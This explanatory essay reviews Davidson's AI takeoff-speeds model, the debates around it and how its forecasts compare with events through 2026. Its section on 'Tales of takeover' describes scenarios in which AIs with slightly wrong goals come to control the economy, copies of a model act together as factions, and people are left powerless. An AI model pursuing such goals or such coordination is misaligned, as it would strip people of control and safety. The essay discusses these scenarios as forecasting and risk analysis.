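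Evolution took about seven million years to get from the ancestors we share with chimps to modern humans. Alexander compared the 500 million years since the Cambrian period with the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, seven million years is about one year of AI research. He called the comparison very forced, but it shows why a transition that was gradual for evolution could look sudden to people building AI.

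Christiano objects that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for technology or science. A few simple changes might have made them much better at both, but evolution wouldn't select for those changes until they helped chimps or their descendants survive. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because nobody had tried to sell anything before. AI companies will be trying to make their products useful from the start, so they are unlikely to miss such large gains.

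The post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this objection into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had always selected for the ability to build up a culture. The second is that AI developers, unlike evolution, will constantly select for whatever makes AI more capable. The objection depends on both claims. For example, if no simple change would have made chimps much better at learning from one another, then the lack of selection for culture doesn't explain why human progress was so abrupt.

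Yudkowsky replied that evolution wasn't selecting humans for science either. It selected them for things like making stone axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains turned out to be able to build nuclear power plants. So a fairly small change in design can bring a huge range of abilities at once, and AI developers might find such a change too. It is fair to infer that this is possible, but the example is weaker evidence about how likely developers are to find the change suddenly, before they have built and sold anything that comes close.

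In 2022 Alexander said that Christiano had persuaded him not to give the chimp argument too much weight. He presents it again in the explainer, more loosely. He writes that lemurs, gibbons, chimps and *Homo erectus* all seem like more or less the same monkey-like creature, and then *Homo sapiens* arrives. A commenter pointed out that *Homo erectus* had stone tools and fire and spread across Africa and much of Eurasia, which no other ape had done. Alexander had mentioned some of this himself in 2022. This evidence makes the leap look more like a series of steps, though still quick by evolution's standards.

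### Cheetahs and cars

Davidson discussed the chimp argument with Nate Soares of MIRI, and the report contains a version that avoids Christiano's objection. In this hypothetical, evolution has been selecting for speed all along. It produces cheetahs and falcons, each a little faster than the last, and then, by a freak coincidence, humans, who run slowly but go on to invent cars and rockets. The leap in speed happens even though evolution was already selecting for it, because one animal has found a completely different way to go fast.

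The AI equivalent would be a new technique, developed within a few months, that makes AI improve orders of magnitude faster. Davidson says the story makes this somewhat more likely, because he would be two to three times as likely to see such evidence if the technique were possible than if it were not. The effect on someone's estimate depends on where they started. If the evidence is three times as likely, a 2 percent probability rises to about 6 percent, and a 20 percent probability rises to about 43 percent.

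Davidson has several reasons for not going further. Nobody has watched evolution select for speed in this way, so nobody knows what would happen. Even if they had, it would be only one example. The comparison would also be closer if AI research were one enormous training run, but researchers keep designing new systems and learning from the old ones. Alexander quotes these reasons but sums them up as "yeah, maybe, I guess", which makes Davidson sound more indifferent than he is.

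Davidson's last reason is that the argument can also be read as evidence for an extremely narrow effective FLOP gap, and that he has better evidence about the gap from other sources. Alexander doesn't see why a new kind of AI should count as a narrow gap. He says it might need far less computing power than existing AI, and a sufficiently clever person might invent it today.

He is right about this. If the gap is narrow, AI can do very little until training runs use nearly as much compute as AGI requires, and then it can suddenly do everything. A new paradigm could also reduce that requirement at any time, which in Davidson's terms would be a sudden jump in software. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, a technique that made training 10,000 times as efficient would take AI across the whole gap at once. The simulation can't produce such a jump, because software in the model improves only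 as fast as researchers work on it.

Elsewhere in the report, Davidson adds ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because takeoff could be fast even with a wide gap if progress is jumpy. Alexander tells readers that the model leaves out MIRI's scenario, but not that Davidson adjusted his final forecast to allow for it.

### A 6 percent chance of a large leap

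The explainer also leaves out the number most directly relevant to the dispute. Davidson puts the chance of a substantial discontinuity around human level at about 6 percent. Using a definition from AI Impacts, he counts a discontinuity as substantial if a single jump achieves more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. He calls the estimate tentative both times he gives it, and it wasn't the main focus of his research.

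Six percent is less than the ten points he adds for a very short takeoff, even though he attributes most of those points to a jump. Both figures can be right, because a jump worth only five years of progress wouldn't count as substantial but could still shorten takeoff to under a year.

Davidson's 6 percent is for a large leap, while Christiano's one in three was for a fast takeoff, which by his economic test could happen without any leap. The two figures therefore don't show that Davidson is the more committed gradualist. He thinks a large leap is unlikely but a very fast takeoff is quite possible, and he puts the chance of a takeoff of less than a year at 25 percent. Readers would have learned more about his position from a single sentence giving both of his numbers than from the division into two schools.

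### Tales of takeover

Alexander followed the explainer with "Tales Of Takeover In CCF-World", a post with three main stories about what might happen if Davidson's forecast is right. He wrote it after talking to people involved with the report, especially Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI.

In the first story, AIs mostly do what people want. Millions of people get assistants as smart as the smartest humans, technology advances quickly, and before the AIs become too powerful to control, people ask them for a way to keep the world safe. In the second, the AIs want something slightly different from human flourishing, but nobody notices or cares until they control most of the economy. By luck, there are so many AIs with such varied goals that they find it useful to keep laws and markets. People end up poor and with little power, like Native Americans in the United States today, but they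 survive. Kokotajlo gave something like this about a 5 percent chance of working. The post has no probabilities for the other stories.

The third story explains why he was so pessimistic. Alexander gives three reasons why the United States doesn't take what Native Americans still have. Many people think it would be wrong, the losses from a fight would outweigh the gains, and other minorities would fear that they were next. AIs might not share the moral objection, and once they were far stronger than people, they would lose little in a fight. The only remaining protection would be some AIs' fear that an attack on humans would put their own rights at risk, but they might easily agree that humans are a special case.

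In one of his shorter sketches, a company or government promises rewards to AIs that admit their goals are wrong. Kokotajlo worried less about whether the AIs would accept than about whether people would keep the promise. In another, all copies of each company's model share values and act together, so the world has perhaps three to ten AI factions instead of millions of independent minds. That would be worse for people, because such factions would have little need for laws that protect individuals.

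Unlike the explainer, the post describes how a gradual takeoff could end badly. People hand over more and more of the economy, and perhaps the armed forces, to AI without any single moment when an AI escapes, because they would otherwise fall behind their rivals.

Alexander says that the stories rely on continuous progress, which gives no single model a chance to get far ahead. This doesn't follow if progress is fast as well as continuous. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, the company's best model will have been trained with about twice as much as its rival's. If effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, which Davidson considers possible, it will have been trained with ten times as much. And if AI is doing most of the research by then, the company with the better AI may pull further ahead. Davidson's forecast could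 therefore lead to a single winner as well as to many competing factions.

### What readers took from it

Many of the first comments on the explainer were about whether AI would get that far. A Tesla owner wrote that the car's self-driving features had improved rapidly for a couple of years and then hardly at all. Another reader listed technologies that had stopped improving when they reached physical limits, such as aircraft, which got no faster after the 1960s. Others asked what it means to automate a job. One asked which AI would climb into the attic to find a leak in the water tank, and concluded that Davidson must mean "white-collar thinky-thinking jobs", which is close to what he does mean.

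Fewer readers took up the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano. One asked whether something that only matches patterns could become a real assistant without a conceptual breakthrough, which is a version of Yudkowsky's question about a missing ingredient. Another, who understood that a gradual takeoff wasn't meant to be reassuring, asked whether Alexander should now raise his estimate of the chance of disaster from 33 percent.

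People who write about AI forecasting adopted the distinction between speed and smoothness. *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, from January 2024, calls Davidson's model the most fleshed-out one available and describes its forecast as quite fast but not very discontinuous. It adds that takeoff could be much faster still, partly because the best possible algorithms may be far better than the human brain. Dozens of other posts and comments link to Davidson's January 2023 announcement. But these writers cite Davidson directly, and most were specialists who could have learned the distinction from him without reading Alexander.

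No survey measured whether the explainer changed lay readers' beliefs, and the clearest recorded change of mind is Alexander's own. The 2021 debate had the Metaculus forecast and Harth's small poll, but nobody seems to have repeated either for the explainer.

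## How the model has fared against events since 2023

The clearest result so far is that Davidson's forecast was too slow in its early years. In a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that even 2043, the model's median date for AGI, now felt late. One of the first long reviews of the report had argued the opposite.

### The case for later dates

Trent Kannegieter wrote *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds* and posted it around the end of 2023, with Davidson's encouragement. He accepted that investment, automation and research would feed one another, but expected them to do so more slowly than in the model.

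He worried that training data would get worse as AI-written text filled the internet, like a photograph of a photograph. If each copy keeps 90 percent of the detail, the seventh has less than half of the original detail. Copyright lawsuits might also stop companies from using some of their data, or even models trained on it. He also saw no good evidence that language models could reason abstractly. Until somebody solved that problem, he expected AI in most jobs to make people more productive without replacing them, however much computing power companies added.

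Kannegieter also thought automation would raise GDP by less than the model assumes, leaving less money to invest. A stronger parallelisation penalty moved full automation from 2040 to 2045 in the playground's best-guess scenario. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could cause another 20 months of delay. In an April 2023 survey he cites, international relations experts put the chance of an attack within a year at about 24 percent.

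Davidson replied that the review made a lot of good points, then concentrated on his disagreements. He suggested that models might be trained on AI-generated data and might get better at abstraction as they grow. He added that investment can rise even if GDP doesn't, as long as a larger share of GDP goes to AI, and that new talent entering the field can make up for some duplicated work. Kannegieter agreed that the last two points mattered, but he still wanted to see AI-generated data that stayed faithful to the real world.

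None of these obstacles has slowed AI much so far. China didn't invade Taiwan in the year the experts were asked about, and the inputs to AI grew faster than in the model. The argument about reasoning has held up worst, since Anthropic now estimates that AI leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. The argument about GDP is still open, because AI hasn't yet automated enough of the economy to test it.

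### Faster growth than Davidson assumed

In 2025 John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model. He raised the growth rate of effective compute and lowered the amount needed for AGI.

According to Epoch's figures, the physical compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Effective compute was therefore growing roughly twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the playground's original settings. A gap of four orders of magnitude takes ten years to cross at 2.5-fold a year, but less than four years at twelvefold, even with no further acceleration.

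Epoch's ties to Davidson would be more of a concern if its data had made his forecast look good.

Crox kept Davidson's estimate that each doubling of research inputs gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. To match Epoch's threefold growth in efficiency, he therefore had to assume that research inputs grew 2.4-fold a year:

2.4^1.25 ≈ 3

Crox's version attributes the faster progress entirely to more research. If instead each unit of research achieved more, AI researchers would speed up progress by more than it predicts. He left the growth of world chip spending unchanged because the AI boom hadn't yet led to a large expansion of chip production.

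### From 2040 to 2028

Crox's other change depends on his estimate that systems such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could automate 1 to 10 percent of AI research tasks in late 2024, with 2.5 percent as his central figure. He based this partly on a test by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. On research engineering problems, the best models matched people who worked for about four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost, though people improved more when given extra time.

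He put the effective compute of these systems at about 10²⁷ FLOP. On Davidson's figures, going from 2.5 percent of tasks to all of them takes about 5.3 orders of magnitude more:

10²⁷ × 10^5.3 ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP

Davidson's best guess was 5,000 times as high. The table shows how each change affects the playground's best-guess date, which is a few years earlier than the Monte Carlo median.

| Settings | Initial growth per year | FLOP to train AGI | Full automation |
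|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5-fold | 10³⁶ | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | 12-fold | 10³⁶ | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2.5-fold | 2 × 10³² | 2032 |
| Both | 12-fold | 2 × 10³² | late 2028 |

The lower requirement moves the date more than faster growth does, but the evidence for it is weaker, and Crox calls it the more debatable change. As a rough check on the low end of his range, he suggested that a researcher earning $500,000 a year might pay $500 a month for AI tools, a little over 1 percent of salary. But Davidson's measure counts only work that AI could take over, and people also pay for tools that help them without replacing any of their work.

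### Three scenarios

Crox's headline date is 2030, not 2028. It is about the average of his three scenarios. He worked them out in spreadsheets, partly so that he could model slower growth in computing power as data centres became too expensive.

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks AI could automate in 2024 | 10 percent | 2.5 percent | 1 percent |
| Gap from 1 to 100 percent, in orders of magnitude | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
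| Growth of physical compute | no slowdown | slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year | slows from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold a year | 3-fold, slowing somewhat | 1.5-fold a year |
| Full automation | end of 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | 2035 or 2036 |

In these scenarios a wider gap delays AGI, because Crox starts from what AI could do in 2024 and adds the gap on top, which raises the requirement for AGI. Davidson holds the requirement fixed, and in his model a wider gap makes AGI arrive sooner.

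Crox's changes affect the length of takeoff much less than its date. He finds that AI takes two or three years to go from doing 20 percent of AI research to doing all of it, compared with four in the original version. Growth in the later years of Davidson's model was already fast, because AI was helping with the research and investors had recognized its potential, so raising the early growth rates made less difference to those years.

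A commenter thought Crox's estimate of about $10 billion for the data centres for his 2027 systems was too low, and Crox agreed that they would probably cost more. But a single training run may use only a small part of a company's computing budget. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024.

### His sketches of 2025 and 2026

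In Crox's central scenario for the end of 2025, AI can automate roughly 10 percent of AI research. He expected the leading companies' revenue to grow three- to tenfold, early AI agents to start working, and Anthropic to reach its AI Safety Level 3. He also expected OpenAI to release o4 but probably not o5.

Much of this was about right. Anthropic introduced its level 3 protections in May 2025. Its annualised revenue rose that year from about $1 billion to about $9 billion, and OpenAI's rose from about $6 billion to more than $20 billion. OpenAI released only a small version of o4 before GPT-5. The 10 percent figure may have been too high, since by Anthropic's measure AI led less than 1 percent of the company's research and development in February 2026, though AI may have been capable of more than the company let it do.

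Crox expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to automate at least 20 percent of AI research, most of society would have become aware of AGI, and people would trust AI to write strong first drafts of academic research and financial models. His forecast for automating AI research looks roughly right, because Anthropic's figure had reached 26 percent by August. He also expected mass layoffs in some industries, but said he had no good sense of their size, which makes that forecast hard to grade. Little time remains for the aggressive scenario to come true, and in August Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

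### Alexander's explanation

In his review, Alexander uses Crox's work to explain why Bio Anchors forecast AGI about twenty years too late. He mainly blames an underestimate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra and Davidson put at about 30 percent a year and Epoch at about 200 percent.

Cotra had relied mostly on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used. That study implies an improvement of about 70 percent a year, and Cotra lowered the figure to be cautious. Later research found that progress looks up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as the image-recognition test, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

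In his review, Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, while it actually got 10.7 times better. Earlier, he explains that Epoch's 10.7 comes from 3.6 times as much compute and algorithms 3.0 times as efficient, so the 3.6 seems to be Epoch's figure for physical compute, repeated in the wrong place. Crox gives 2.5 for Davidson, and Cotra's growth rates come to about 2.3. On those figures, both forecasts were too low by a factor of more than four each year, not the factor of three that Alexander's numbers imply.

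Alexander's other mistake is to say that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. In Crox's calculation, the faster growth alone gives late 2034, and reaching 2030 also takes the lower requirement for AGI, which Alexander doesn't mention. He also slightly overstates how much of the model's error comes from algorithms. Correcting the estimate for algorithms multiplies Davidson's yearly growth by about 2.3, and correcting the one for physical compute multiplies it by almost 1.9 more.

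Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026) relayed a deeper objection from David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had guessed that AI in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this on comparisons between technology and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. But even if algorithmic efficiency grows by 30 percent a year, it increases about 190-fold in twenty years, so the same answer can't be right at both times. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

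The objection applies to Davidson too, because he got his requirement for AGI by multiplying Cotra's by ten. Crox's method avoids the comparison with brains but depends on his guess about what AI could do in 2024.

Alexander also credits Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had warned that Bio Anchors was overconfident because it used single values for the pace of hardware and algorithmic progress. Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis did better in this respect. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10 percent chance of AGI as early as forecasters now expect it, while the 80 percent range in Davidson's model starts in mid-2029, so it just includes 2030.

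### Did social pressure shape the forecasts?

A reader of the review doubted that one bad parameter was the real problem. The reader suggested that social pressure may have already determined which answer was respectable, and that Cotra would have offset a higher figure for algorithms by adjusting something else. The reader was alleging ordinary motivated reasoning, not deception. As evidence, the reader noted that Cotra later moved her forecast in the same direction as general opinion, although she attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, not to events.

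Alexander answered that looking into the history had made him believe this less. He said Cotra had almost no other research on algorithmic progress to choose from, and her date would have been much too late even if she had rounded the figure up. The study's unadjusted figure of 70 percent a year supports the point about rounding, since it is still far below 200 percent. The reader replied that Cotra's own revision listed about five changes that brought AGI closer, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress. She evidently had other ways to reach an earlier date, which means she could have been biased but doesn't show that she was.

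Yudkowsky made a related criticism of Open Philanthropy as a whole in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. A respondent with some inside knowledge agreed that around 2020 the organisation's views amounted to a median of about 30 years until AGI and a 10 percent chance of ruin. But the respondent denied that it had set out to promote them, and pointed out that Davidson's report implied much earlier dates than Bio Anchors.

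Davidson announced the draft about two months after ChatGPT came out, but an engineer who had worked on the model said its basic argument already existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson had spent the following year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results, and the report was nearly final before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against the suspicion that Open Philanthropy held the report back until short timelines were respectable, though it doesn't rule out a preference for cautious inputs.

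### Can a detailed model rescue a bad guess?

Alexander admired how much Bio Anchors had got right. He thought that Cotra correctly expected progress to come from computing power, and that correcting two growth rates would have given a valuable forecast. He even defended its strangest estimate, which was based on all the computing done by animal brains during evolution, most of it in nematode worms. He argued that the highest and lowest estimates cancelled out, so removing them hardly changed the result.

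A reply on LessWrong, a forum popular with rationalists, rejected this defence. Its author agreed that rough estimates can work well, because errors in separate steps partly cancel. If an estimate multiplies five numbers and each is typically wrong by a factor of two, the typical error in the result is:

2^√5 ≈ 4.7

The author then estimated the number of car dealerships in the United States by assuming that 300 million people each buy a car every five years, each sale takes two hours, and a dealership has ten salespeople who each work 2,000 hours a year. That gives 6,000 dealerships, but the real number is about 60,000. The author had never bought a car or lived in the United States.

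On this view, averaging helps only if the person making the estimates understands the subject. The amount of computing in nematodes has no clear connection with how hard it is to build AGI, so including it should have raised doubts about the other estimates too. The author compared Cotra to an economist who includes the return of Christ and the arrival of rich aliens in a growth forecast, then says the two cancel out.

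The reply is stronger as criticism of the AGI requirement than of Davidson's model as a whole. His account of how AI speeds up research doesn't depend on nematodes, and people who reject Cotra's number can enter their own, as Crox did.

The author also argued that AI had sped up partly because companies let models think for longer, a change in how AI improves that Yudkowsky might have claimed as a success. GPT-5 took only about 2.5 times as much compute to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Alexander had considered longer thinking but thought it was too small a change to count as the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted. A commenter partly agreed with Alexander, because longer thinking soon costs more than hiring a person.

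### Where the 20 percent mark stands

The closest thing to a current measurement of automation comes from Anthropic, an AI company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, and estimates that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's in August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish such measures regularly.

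*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate Claude grader rated each category on an automation scale that Epoch had proposed. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

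The 26 percent can't be compared directly with Davidson's 20 percent. Anthropic looked at one kind of work in one unusually well-equipped company, while Davidson's measure covers the world economy. Claude also rated its own contribution. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so AI hasn't necessarily replaced them. On the other hand, Davidson asks what AI could do, which may be more than Anthropic has let it do so far.

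Davidson's assumptions allow a rough conversion between AI's share of AI research tasks and its share of the economy's cognitive tasks. In the model, AI can do about 20 percent of AI research tasks when it can do 6 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, and perhaps 40 percent when it can do 20 percent. If Anthropic's figure measured the same thing, it would correspond to about 10 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks. AI would then be past the model's wake-up threshold but only about halfway to the start of takeoff.

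There is less evidence from other kinds of work. Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI couldn't automate its jobs yet. Epoch's staff do the kind of cognitive work Davidson had in mind, but 11 tasks are too few to estimate what percentage of such work AI could automate across the economy.

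### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In February 2026 Alexander wrote that the effects of AI improving itself had barely begun. By November the evidence had changed. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main finding, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

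This is the best evidence so far for the feedback loop in Davidson's model. His formula predicts that automating 26 percent of research tasks would speed up research by 1.35 to 2.5 times, and METR's estimate falls in that range. But the match is partly luck, because METR's comparison starts in October 2025 and Claude still led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's work in February. If AI caused most of the acceleration, much of it must have come from AI helping people, which a count of automated tasks doesn't include.

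Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, and that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In this approach, AI helps researchers design, train, debug and improve its successors. His general statement is weaker evidence than METR's comparison over time, and it doesn't show what share of the world's cognitive tasks AI can do.

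Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Wake-up and the three years

The evidence is now strong enough to judge two parts of the forecast. Effective compute grew much faster than in Davidson's settings, and wake-up will almost certainly come before 2034. By early 2025, companies had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in AI, although Crox noted that Davidson had imagined trillions spread across the whole supply chain. If Claude's 26 percent is even roughly comparable with the model's measure, AI has already passed the 20 percent of AI research associated with wake-up.

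Investors probably moved early, before AI could do 6 percent of the economy's tasks, and AI probably needed less compute to reach that point. But Davidson already assumed that spending on the largest training run would roughly double each year before wake-up, and Crox raised this only to 2.5-fold. The boom in training budgets is therefore weaker evidence of an early wake-up than it looks.

The three-year takeoff remains untested. Nobody has shown that AI has passed the 20 percent mark, so the three years may not have begun. Later forecasts don't settle the question either, because most use different milestones. For instance, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99 percent of AI research, but doesn't forecast how long the rest of the economy would take.

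The model couldn't be judged quickly even if it were known when AI reached the 20 percent mark. If that happened on 1 January 2027, the model's 80 percent range for full automation would run from October 2027 to mid-2039.
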